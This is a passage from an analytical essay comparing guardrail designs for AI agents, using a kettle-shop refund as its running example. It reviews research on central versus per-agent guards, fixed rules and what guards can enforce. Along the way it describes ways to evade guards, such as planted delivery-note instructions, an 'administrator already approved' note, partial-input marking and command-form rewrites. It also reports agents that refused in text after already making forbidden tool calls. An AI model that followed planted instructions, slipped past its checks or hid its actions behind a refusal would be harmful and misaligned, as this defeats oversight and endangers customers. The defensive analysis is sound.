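Accounts and applications can add their own guardrails. Bedrock enforces these alongside the central policy, and where settings conflict, the stricter one applies. Local teams can therefore tighten the central policy but can't loosen it. If the kettle shop's parent company also owned a pharmacy, a central ban on discussing medicines would stop the pharmacy's agent from working until the security team excluded its account. In practice, the central policy can include only rules that suit every application it covers.

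Central control spreads mistakes as quickly as fixes. AWS warns that a central guardrail causes failures if it includes automated reasoning checks, which central enforcement doesn't support. Calls to models that can't work with guardrails, such as embedding models, also return errors. AWS therefore advises companies to attach a new policy to a few accounts first.

A team could also bypass the guardrail by marking only part of an input for checking. For this reason, AWS recommends a setting that ignores the marks. However, the sample configuration in its January 2026 documentation follows them, so a company that copied the sample would still allow the bypass.

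The feature covers only model calls that go through Bedrock. If the shop ran its planning agent on another provider's model, the customer's message would not pass through the guardrail. The guardrail also doesn't inspect the payment tool directly.

### Uber's test of what is normal for each agent

The main objection to a single policy is that it can't describe what is normal for each agent, as a guard built for one component can. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber handles this in its customer-facing agents with a guardrail that checks each user message and each final reply against a written description of what that agent is for.

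To test it, they built a benchmark called PAGE with 2,180 messages for four imaginary agents, which handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Each message is either a user's request or an agent's reply. The messages came from several places:

- People wrote the tasks and attack goals in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Meta also used, and 234 messages come from there.
- Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 972 harmless or off-topic messages.
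- Templates produced 582 attacks and mixed messages, partly because Claude refused to write attacks.
- Another 288 are valid requests for one agent that the researchers sent to a different one, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.
- The last 104 are harmful requests from AgentHarm, another public benchmark.

The main comparison leaves out 180 messages that mix a valid request with a forbidden one. Of the remaining 2,000, the guardrail should allow 1,004 and block 996. The researchers gave the same classifier different information about each agent.

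| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Attacks detected | Out-of-scope messages detected | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| A list of allowed requests and replies | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden ones only | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
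| Both lists | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The generic guardrail wrongly approved 249 messages, and the revised list reduced this to 47. Of the 202 corrected mistakes, about 180 were out-of-scope messages and about 22 were attacks. A separate statement of scope therefore mostly helped keep agents to their jobs. That is useful to a company, but an off-topic reply, such as a travel agent writing a poem, does less damage than a leaked passport number.

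The comparison favours the lists in two ways. The researchers labelled the messages using the same lists of allowed requests that they gave the guardrail, so the lists match the correct labels by design. The generic guardrail had only a broad description of the agent and could not have known every boundary. The researchers also revised the list after studying its mistakes on the benchmark. When they revised it on one part of the data and tested it on another to check for overfitting, accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%.

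Strict scope led the guardrail to block 92% of mixed messages, although each contained a legitimate request. A customer who asked the shop for her $60 and a scone recipe would probably get neither.

### Why Uber's design is a mixture

Persona Guardrail combines parts of both approaches. A central team maintains one list of known attacks, such as jailbreaks and attempts to extract an agent's instructions, which every agent's guardrail uses. Each agent also has its own lists of allowed requests and replies, which its team edits through a shared registry. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produces all the verdicts. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it is nearly as fast as a much smaller model.

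Uber also trained a classifier on examples from particular agents. It did well on those agents but worse on new ones or when an agent's job changed. A very small general model, with 3 billion parameters, approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests, while Qwen3-30B-A3B approved at least 99%. In a load test on one GPU, a check with the chosen model took a median of about 20 to 25 milliseconds. About 93% of each prompt is instructions and policy that stay the same between requests, so the server can reuse its earlier work on that part.

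Pal and colleagues argue against building an independent guardrail for each agent because a company with many agents would soon find the guardrails hard to manage. With the shared list, someone who spots a new attack on one agent can add it once and protect every other agent. The paper doesn't report how many hours this saves, so the upkeep argument is also untested here.

Uber still has to maintain a statement of scope for every agent. A language model drafts the first version from the agent's code, tools and instructions. The guardrail then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and developers add legitimate requests that the draft missed. Each later revision must pass tests on standard cases, attacks and real traffic, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. This is specialist work for each agent, but it produces text instead of a trained model, and Uber can restore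 the previous version if something goes wrong.

The shared attack list seems at odds with the benchmark, where adding a list of forbidden requests cut the miss rate from 4.7% to 2.0% but more than doubled the false-block rate. Uber tries to limit conflicts between the lists by removing overlaps. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production, but don't say how many interactions these figures are based on. The system also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit.

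The tests cover only a malicious user who types messages and reads the replies. They exclude instructions planted in documents or tool results, poisoned tools and memory, and attacks spread over several messages. The four agents' job descriptions come from AgentDojo, but the tests don't use its tools or planted attacks.

In a smaller test, other AI models tried to get past the guardrail. Even when the attackers had the exact list of allowed requests, the guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks from the most capable model. But the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of first attempts, so a determined person might succeed more often.

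In the refund workflow, Uber's guardrail would check the customer's opening message and the closing email, but not the delivery note with the planted instruction or the payment that followed. Pal and colleagues plan to add checks on tool calls before they run.

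## The case for fixed rules and narrow permissions

Uber's guardrail, like most of the guards in the previous two sections, uses a trained model to judge text, and such models sometimes make mistakes. Some security specialists therefore think that limiting what an agent can do matters more than choosing between many guard models and one. If the payment tool can only return a customer's own money to her own card, an attacker who fools the agent and every guard gains very little.

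David Brauchler, who leads the AI security practice at the consultancy NCC Group, argued for fixed rules and narrow permissions in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference. He called guardrails "statistical measures" that offer no hard guarantee, and said they should back up first-order security controls rather than replace them. He compared them to web application firewalls, which filter suspicious traffic before it reaches a website. His slides imagine a history in which developers relied on these firewalls as their first and often only defence, and websites stayed vulnerable. The slides also include AI applications that exposed administrator passwords or let an outsider run code on internal systems, but they give no failure rates, so they don't show how often guardrails fail.

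Brauchler's main principle is that a model should be trusted exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives. An agent should therefore lose access to its sensitive tools as soon as it reads text that an outsider could have written. This rule is hard to apply to a refund agent, which has to read what customers write and also pay them. Brauchler would split the work between two models. A low-privilege model reads the untrusted text and passes on only a safe type of data, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. In the kettle shop, it could pass on an order number and the reason "arrived broken". The model that can pay would never receive the planted delivery note, although an attacker could still get the first model to pass on the wrong order number.

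### A refund rule in code

Suppose the shop's rule is "refund at most the order value, only to the original card". When the planning agent proposes a payment, a short program between the agent and the payment tool can check it:

1. It looks up the order in the shop's database and confirms that it belongs to the logged-in customer.
2. It adds the proposed amount to any earlier refunds on that order and compares the sum with the order total.
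3. It compares the destination card with the card that paid.
4. If a check fails or a record is missing, the program blocks the payment and tells the agent why.

Every fact the program checks comes from the shop's own records. A planted note claiming that a manager approved a $600 refund has no effect, because the program never reads it. The shop can also narrow the tool so that it accepts only an order number and an amount and looks up the card on its own, which prevents the agent from naming a different card.

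No database field shows whether the customer wanted a refund. She may have wanted a new kettle instead. The shop can check part of this by showing her a button that confirms the amount and the card. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses confirmations like this, each valid once and only for the exact action the customer approved. The researchers wrote its rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the software allows a tool call only when the rules do. The proof doesn't cover whether a free-form conversation is correctly turned into a record of consent, or whether the rules match what the company meant.

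How well fixed checks work depends heavily on how carefully they are written. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) ran 33 working attack variants against four levels of fixed check.

| Fixed check | Attack variants admitted |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted tools | 27 of 33 |
| Simple checks on each tool's inputs | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened checks on the inputs | 6 of 33 |
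| Permissions limited to the current task, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 of 33 |

Some variants exploited sloppy matching. For example, a check that only asks whether an address ends in "shop.com" would also accept "fakeshop.com".

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested two small open models with real attacks. Behind the strictest check, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger in 84%, and the check let through 1.3% and 7.7% respectively. A detector model combined with markings on untrusted text let through 12% on the smaller model and 0% on the larger, where it did better than the fixed check. These attacks did not adapt to the defences. In a simulation, a persistent attacker eventually beat every combination of prompts and detectors, but the simulation assumed that such defences weaken with each attempt, and the larger model's results contradicted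 that assumption. Aljumaily and colleagues also cite Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

### How many requirements rules can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a realistic policy could be enforced with fixed rules, which they call symbolic guardrails. They reviewed 80 agent security and safety benchmarks and found that 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term.

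Hong and colleagues then examined three sets of requirements. One came from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and another from CAR-bench, a test of in-car voice assistants. The third was for a medical-records assistant whose benchmark had no safety policy, so they had language models write one, partly through an engineering method for finding hazards. After they removed sentences that weren't requirements on the agent's behaviour, 126 requirements remained.

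| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple methods, mostly checks on a tool's inputs like those in the refund example, were enough for 88 of the 93. The other five needed software that tracks the order of events or the flow of information.

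The remaining 33 requirements mostly concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program can't reliably determine whether a customer has asked. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program could enforce this, but many customers with a fair claim would never type that exact reply.

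Hong and colleagues measured the effect on the agents' work by running the agents with and without the rules. The agents had the full written policy in their instructions both times.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
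| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations were guaranteed to fall to zero because Hong and colleagues counted only violations that the checks block. It is more informative that the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without the checks. The gains for the in-car and medical agents were statistically significant, but the two airline gains could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns which rule it broke and tries a permitted action instead of finishing the task wrongly. Sankar and colleagues found some support for this with smaller models. Task success fell from 72.7% without guardrails to 68.9% when the agent learned only that a call had been blocked. When the agent also received the reason and a hint, success was 70.9%, which was not significantly below the unguarded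 rate.

### A limit on every guard

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied mathematically what any guardrail can achieve when it must decide before an action takes effect. Ray defines a policy as a set of permitted sequences of actions. Under Ray's definition, a guardrail fully enforces a policy if it never lets a violation through and never blocks or changes the actions of an agent that follows the policy.

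Ray assumes that the guardrail has every fact it needs and that the facts are correct. Even then, it can fully enforce a policy only if every violation happens at an identifiable moment and the guardrail can track the history needed to spot it. It can enforce a daily cap on refunds by keeping a running total and blocking any payment that would exceed the cap. It can't fully enforce a rule that every refund must eventually be followed by an email, because when the agent proposes the refund, nobody knows whether the email will follow. If the guardrail allows the payment, it can't take the money back, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent the email.

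Many checks don't have all the facts, and then misses trade off against false blocks. For example, suppose a guard must decide whether a refund claim is honest from the customer's message alone, and the messages divide like this (the numbers are invented):

| Signs of fraud in the message | Share of fraudulent claims | Share of honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 2% |
| Weak | 30% | 18% |
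| None | 10% | 80% |

If the guard blocks only messages with strong signs, it misses 40% of the fraud and blocks 2% of honest customers. If it also blocks messages with weak signs, it misses 10% and blocks 20%. It can catch all the fraud only by blocking everyone.

Ray's theorem, which applies a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that the best guard ranks events by the ratio

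P(evidence | violation) / P(evidence | no violation)

and blocks from the top down until its miss rate is low enough. No rule, combination of guards or wrapper that uses the same evidence can achieve a lower false-block rate at that miss rate. In the example, no guard that reads only the message can miss 10% of the fraud and block fewer than 20% of honest customers.

Under the theorem, five guards that read the same message face the same limit as one. A real guard usually falls short of that limit, so several together may still do better than any one of them. The shop needs new evidence, such as the order record, to get past the limit. Fixed checks use this kind of evidence.

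Small miss rates also add up over a long task. If each of ten harmful steps has an independent 5% chance of getting past the guard, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The theorem assumes that blocking one action doesn't change what the agent tries next, but Ray's experiments show that this isn't always true. Ray reran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a 7-billion-parameter model as its guard. An attack succeeded only without the guard in 29 cases and only with it in 22. A test on recorded runs would have missed those 22. In a larger test of 949 runs, a 3-billion-parameter guard cut attack success from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

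Ray also found that a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 guard models. Such a note would not affect the program that compares a refund with the order total.

### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions can also block harmless tasks. Sankar and colleagues tested a deployment in which agents could read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changing anything, success on them stayed at about 75%.

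Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found a similar pattern with less drastic rules. Their software uses a language model to turn a written policy into fixed checks, then tests the checks for defects before using them. The rules mostly forbid an agent to act on a person, address or account that the user didn't name. On four sets of office tasks, success on harmless work fell by 5 points for travel, 8 for banking, 23 for general office work and 76 for the messaging app Slack. Success fell most where the agent had to find out from a document or message whom to contact. For example, when a banking user asked the agent to pay a bill, the rule blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. It would block a payment to an attacker's account for the same reason.

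The shop's refund rule avoids most of this loss because the shop already has the right card number. Hong and colleagues' rules also relied on facts the company had on file, which may explain why their agents didn't lose any work.

### The reply: nobody can write down everything

Rules cover only what someone thought to write down. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fixed checks backed by a sandbox (an isolated place to try out an action) cut attack success from 98.3% to 7.7%. But it concludes that fixed checks are "limited to enumerable structure", meaning things that somebody can list in advance.

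Yu and colleagues' guardrail had a gap of this kind in the rule the kettle shop needs. Their checks cut the share of an online shop agent's changes that broke policy from 30.8% to 6.9%. Just over half of the remaining violations fell under two clauses that their software had never turned into rules, one of which covers where a refund may go. The separate, hand-written checker that counted the violations had also missed these violations until an audit found a refund to the wrong card. When Yu and colleagues added both clauses to the checker, the measured violation rate with the guardrail on rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

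A permitted action can also cause harm. A rule may allow the email agent to write to the customer, but it won't detect a phishing link in the message. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel runs, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time with the guardrail, compared with 41.0% without it.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared how well hand-written rules and general language models judged the actions of agents that run commands on computers and cloud services. Each action had a correct verdict of allow, warn, block or review. On 630 actions of the kind the rules were designed for, the rules chose the correct verdict 95.4% of the time and the best model 91.0%. On 189 unfamiliar actions, the rules' accuracy fell to 48.1%, while three strong general models scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. The rules allowed 52.9% of the dangerous unfamiliar actions,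 sometimes with a warning, and flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones.

Yang then wrote more rules for cloud services, using other examples of the same kinds of threat, and accuracy rose only to 56%. In three categories, including database access, it didn't change. Yang says this is because many dangerous commands look just like harmless ones. For example, an engineer who reads a stored password to fix a fault may type the same command as a thief.

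This is strong evidence against rules that match patterns in the text of a command. It is weaker evidence against rules like the refund check, which compares a proposed action with the company's records. Ray's theorem also applies to the models, because a model that reads only the command can't tell two identical commands apart either. The models must have used differences in wording or context that the rules missed. The unfamiliar set is also small, and about half of it is attacks that Yang thinks rules can't catch.

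The scope of the agent's job probably matters more than the choice between rules and models. Hong and colleagues' review found checkable rules for an agent's whole job in five benchmarks, all for agents with a limited set of tasks and tools, and in none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents. A shop can list what its refund agent may do, but the maker of an assistant that runs any command on a laptop would struggle to write such a list.

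Yang's system uses both rules and a model. On the 630 familiar actions, the rules decided first and the model could only make the verdict stricter, which raised accuracy from 95.4% to 98.3%. On the unfamiliar actions, the model led, because building on the rules made the results worse. Yang chose the arrangement for each test set, but a company would have to recognise for itself when its agents were taking actions its rules weren't written for.

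## Does a specialised guard detect more than a general one?

Companies still need guard models for events that fixed rules can't classify, such as an instruction planted in a delivery note. They can train one model for all such events or several specialised ones. In the tests below, the two designs are almost equally good at telling safe events from unsafe ones. Specialised guards are better at detecting agent misbehaviour and identifying the kind of harm, but a single small model performs nearly as well as some of them when its training examples are varied enough.

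### Task interference

The main theoretical argument for narrow guards is task interference. A model that learns several jobs uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all of them. If two jobs need different decision boundaries, a change that improves one can worsen the other, and the model may end up with a compromise that fits neither well.

Mo and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. The command contains nothing hateful or violent, so it may not fit the usual definitions of harmful content or a cyberattack, but it still breaks a basic rule for agents.

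The kettle shop has the same conflict. If a customer threatens to burn down the warehouse, the guard should react to her words, even though the agent does nothing wrong by looking up her order. If the agent politely refunds the same order twice, the guard should react to the action and ignore the polite wording. A single model has to learn when wording matters, which a large enough model could probably do from context. Only experiments can show whether interference matters at the model sizes companies use.

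### RouteGuard against single models

Mo and colleagues built a benchmark called GuardZoo to test whether specialised guards detect more than general ones. It contains 32,460 prompts, conversations and records of agent runs from nine existing datasets, with the harms sorted into 15 categories. Three language models from different companies labelled every sample, and people decided the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed. About half the samples are unsafe, and 35% of those fall into more than one category.

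The researchers then trained RouteGuard, the router with five experts described earlier. Each expert is a copy of the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a safety model, fine-tuned on one group of harms. The routers are Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers also fine-tuned single models on the same data, so the training examples don't explain any difference between the designs.

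They scored the guards partly by F1, which combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The shop's guardrail in the first section stopped 30 of 40 attacks and 24 honest messages, so its F1 would be 60 / (60 + 24 + 10), or 64%. When a guard has to name the category of harm, micro F1 is the formula applied to the total counts across all categories. Macro F1 is the average of each category's F1, so rare harms count as much as common ones. Mo and colleagues calculated micro and macro F1 on unsafe samples only, so neither reflects false alarms on harmless messages.

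| System | Total parameters | Accuracy, familiar sources | Micro F1, familiar sources | Accuracy, unseen sources | Micro F1, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 89.17% | 71.27% | 83.13% | 34.59% |
| Single Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.99% | 71.84% | 81.45% | 23.08% |
| Single Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 8 billion | 88.20% | 70.35% | 84.77% | 46.38% |
| RouteGuard, 4-billion router | 7 billion | 89.21% | 71.88% | 86.76% | 53.08% |
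| RouteGuard, 8-billion router | 11 billion | 89.19% | 72.21% | 87.09% | 53.00% |

Accuracy here means the share of samples correctly labelled safe or unsafe. On familiar sources, RouteGuard's lead over the best single model is 0.04 percentage points, or about two samples in a test of roughly 5,200. This is close to the test proposed earlier for Premise 1, because RouteGuard with the smaller router has 7 billion parameters in total, the larger single Qwen3Guard has 8 billion, and both designs used the same training data. The two designs tied, but the test also needs a comparison of miss rates at the same false-block rate, which Mo and colleagues don't report.

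The unseen sources are two datasets held out of training. On these, RouteGuard was better at identifying the category of harm, with a micro F1 of 53.08% against 46.38% for the best single model. It was no better at detecting unsafe samples, with an F1 of 66.05% against 66.11% for Llama Guard 3. Both datasets come from content moderation and contain no records of agents' runs, so the results are weak evidence of how RouteGuard would handle an unfamiliar tool.

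Identifying the type of harm matters if a company responds differently to each type. The shop might refer a customer who mentions self-harm to a trained person and report a planted instruction to its security team. If it just blocks every unsafe event, the better category scores help it little.

### Where the small experts win

Results differ greatly between kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. Mo and colleagues also compared each expert with single models on the expert's own group of harms, using macro F1.

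| Group of harms | Expert, 0.6 billion | Single model, 0.6 billion | Single model, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37% | 80.64% | 83.12% |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68% | 80.62% | 81.37% |
| Physical harm | 78.63% | 73.12% | 78.34% |
| Social risks | 70.66% | 68.94% | 74.23% |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53% | 82.58% | 82.80% |

The agent-safety expert scored 11 points higher than a single model 13 times its size. This fits with task interference, since unauthorised actions are the harm least like the others. The small experts did worse than the large single model on non-violent misconduct and on social risks such as hate speech and misinformation.

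The expert's 14-point lead over the single model of its own size barely affects RouteGuard's overall score because agent safety accounts for only 629 of the 10,647 unsafe GuardZoo samples that have a single category. Unauthorised actions are the main danger in the refund workflow, so this row is more relevant to the shop than the average. However, the comparison favours the experts, because the agent-safety expert has only one category to detect while the single model has to choose among 15, and because these scores exclude cases in which the router sends an event to the wrong expert.

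### The router is a general guard

RouteGuard works best when its router is larger than its experts. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, its safe/unsafe accuracy was 86.28%, below the 87.41% of a single model of that size. A 4-billion-parameter router raised accuracy to 89.21%. Making the experts larger helped little.

The router's task is harder than the experts' because it must decide which messages need no expert, which is the same safe/unsafe decision a general guard makes. An expert can correct the router's false alarms but not its misses. When Mo and colleagues tried four simpler routers with the same experts, accuracy fell to between 71% and 80%. A company that chooses this design therefore still depends on one general model to catch unsafe messages at the first step.

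A company can avoid this dependence by using plain code to match each event to a guard, as Kachuee and colleagues do. Code can't choose a guard by kind of harm in the same way, because a single message may contain a threat, an injection or both.

### Adding a new kind of threat

The clearest practical advantage of separate experts may be that they are easier to maintain. Mo and colleagues introduced their five groups of harms one at a time, starting with agent safety. For each new group, they trained the single models further, while for RouteGuard they trained one new expert, left the existing experts unchanged and updated the router with a 20% sample of data from all the groups.

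After these updates, the single models became worse at naming harms, especially as measured by macro and micro F1. This is a known problem called catastrophic forgetting. RouteGuard held up better because most of its parameters didn't change.

The comparison gave RouteGuard an advantage, however. Its router received examples of the old harms along with the new ones, and Mo and colleagues don't describe a single model that received the same examples. A fairer comparison would train a single model on the new harm plus the same 20% sample of old examples. That model might forget much less.

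### One model trained on several formats

The strongest evidence for a general guard comes from *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that guards fail largely because the same harm appears in different formats. In the kettle shop, a leak of another customer's address could appear as a request in a chat, a database lookup in the middle of a long run, or a message from one agent to another. A guard trained only on chats may recognise the first and miss the others.

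Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, as records of one agent's run, and as records of several agents working together. Including the original prompts and replies, the training set has 8,482 samples. The agent records include both safe and unsafe versions, so a model trained on them can't simply learn that a certain format is dangerous.

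They then fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the same model from which Mo and colleagues made their experts. Training had three objectives:

- The model had to label each sample safe or unsafe.
- Its internal representations of the same case in different formats had to move closer together, and those of other cases or opposite verdicts further apart. This is called contrastive learning.
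- Its confidence had to match how reliably it judged the same case in other formats, with a heavier penalty for too much confidence than for too little.

The resulting guard, UniGuard, was tested on three benchmarks whose formats differ from its training data. ATBench contains long records of agents using tools. PolicyGuardBench pairs such records with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs an interaction with a policy. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsafe cases, and the last column averages the other three.

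| Guard | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Prompts and replies | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | Prompts and replies | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | Prompts and replies | 8.3% | 8.0% | 70.4% | 28.9% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion | Agents' runs | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
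| PolicyGuard, 4 billion | Policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% | 55.5% |
| DynaGuard, 4 billion | Written policies | 60.5% | 59.3% | 75.5% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General use | 61.9% | 63.0% | 75.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% | 75.1% |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion | Several formats | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 68.7% |

UniGuard scored 45 points higher on average than the model it started from. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and replies, its F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average, so it learned the new formats with little loss on the old ones. PolicyGuard, the clearest example of the danger of a narrow guard, scored best on its own benchmark and worst on ATBench.

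But every specialised guard beat UniGuard on the kind of event it was built for. If the shop always sent each event to the right guard, the three specialists would average 78.1%, more than nine points above UniGuard. Pham and colleagues object that this leaves companies to "stitch together a zoo of guardrails", but a shop with a few fixed formats might find that acceptable.

Part of the specialists' lead may also come from familiar test data. PolicyGuard and PolicyGuardBench were built by one team, DynaGuard and DynaBench by another, and AgentDoG and ATBench have several researchers in common. In the tests described earlier, AdaGuard and DynaGuard also had an advantage on their own teams' benchmarks.

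F1 scores can also overrate a guard that flags too many runs. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and F1 for several guards on ATBench, and these figures imply that 42% to 49% of the benchmark's runs are unsafe. If Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on the same version, a guard that flagged every run would have an F1 between 59% and 65%, not far below UniGuard's 66.4%. Pham and colleagues don't report false-block rates, so it's unclear how many safe runs UniGuard would block.

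UniGuard's confidence scores may be more useful than its verdicts alone. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold below which the guard would pass a case to a person or a stronger model. UniGuard decided 73% to 78% of cases itself on the three benchmarks. A version trained without the confidence objective decided only 34% to 42%, although it was more accurate on those cases.

### Why guards trained on text miss harmful actions

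The prompt-and-reply guards scored low on ATBench partly because a dangerous action can look ordinary. Ray tested Llama Guard 3 on 35 attack goals and 97 harmless user tasks from AgentDojo. The guard flagged 54% of the attack goals and 10% of the harmless tasks. On a separate set of 60 hand-picked actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the harmless actions.

Input format can't explain the difference between these results, because the AgentDojo items were plain sentences, which Llama Guard 3 should handle well, while the hand-picked actions were tool calls. Ray's explanation is that a list of kinds of harmful content only partly covers violations of an agent's policy. An instruction to send money to an account contains no hate speech or violence, and a customer might legitimately write the same sentence.

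Whether a tool call is authorised often depends on who requested it. Ray presented 123 tool calls from AgentDojo twice with identical wording, once as a request from the trusted user and once as a request from untrusted tool output. A guard that receives only the call can't distinguish the two versions. When a general model with 7 billion parameters also received the source of the request, it gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

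Zheng and colleagues found a similar divide on two tests from *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduced a benchmark for judging single steps of an agent's work. In the first test, based on AgentDojo, the danger usually comes from a planted instruction. In the second, based on AgentHarm, the user's own request is harmful. These are the F1 scores:

| Guard | Built for | Planted instructions | Harmful requests |
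|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Prompts and replies | 0.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Prompts and replies | 26.1% | 82.3% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion | Agents' runs | 55.6% | 66.6% |
| TS-Guard, 7 billion | Single steps | 83.5% | 76.4% |
| StepGuard, 4 billion | Single steps and whole runs | 93.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | General use | 90.3% | 76.4% |

Llama Guard 3 did better than StepGuard when the request was harmful, but far worse when the request was innocent and the harmful instruction came from elsewhere. Text guards and action guards therefore seem to complement each other. StepGuard also matched GPT-5.4, a far larger general model, on these two tests. This supports the claim that a small guard can do well if it specialises in agents' actions.

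A guard that checks only an agent's words can also miss what the agent does. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six leading models through 17,420 tests in areas such as medicine and finance. In some runs, the agent refused a harmful request in its final text but had already made the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the agents had extra safety instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in text.

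Cartagena and Teixeira tested agents rather than guards, so their results don't measure how well any guard detects these calls, but they do show why checking the final reply isn't enough. In the kettle shop, the agent might copy another customer's address to an outside system, then email the attacker that the shop can't send it to him. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap in simulated financial transactions. Two models followed every rule in text-only tests but broke the same rules in up to 85% of cases once they had tools.

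### The same action written differently

Guards built for agents have their own weakness with format. Most are trained on structured tool calls that list the tool's name and inputs, but programming agents often write the same action as a line of code or a command. The shop's refund might appear as `refund(order=1182, amount=60)` or as `refund --order 1182 --amount 60`.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (*ToolRosetta*, 2026) rewrote the actions in the two ToolSafe tests in this way. They kept the user's request, the history and the correct verdict the same, and used a program to check that each rewritten action had the same tool and inputs. They then compared the verdicts of eleven guards.

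On the AgentDojo test, the command form raised the false-block rates of four of the five specialised guards by 21 to 47 points. TS-Guard's rose from 8% to 29%. Claude Sonnet 5's rose by 2.5 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts as before. StepGuard, the fifth specialised guard, also stayed steady, so training a guard for agents doesn't by itself make it fragile. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on pairs of runs that begin identically and then diverge, one into a safe action and the other into an unsafe one, which may have taught it to ignore surface details. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the reason.

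Demirkiran and Ernstberger report that *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that guards' accuracy on records of tool calls was more closely related to their skill with structured data than to their resistance to jailbreaks.

A company can repair some of this damage without changing the guard. A program of about 40 lines restored the original verdicts by converting the rewritten actions back to the structured form. This worked only because the researchers' rewriting was reversible, and it wouldn't handle arbitrary code written by an agent. The problem might never arise for the shop, whose payment tool accepts one fixed form, but a specialised guard's published score could be badly misleading for a company with programming agents.

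### Model, training data or policy text

Several of these experiments change one ingredient at a time, which helps to separate the causes.

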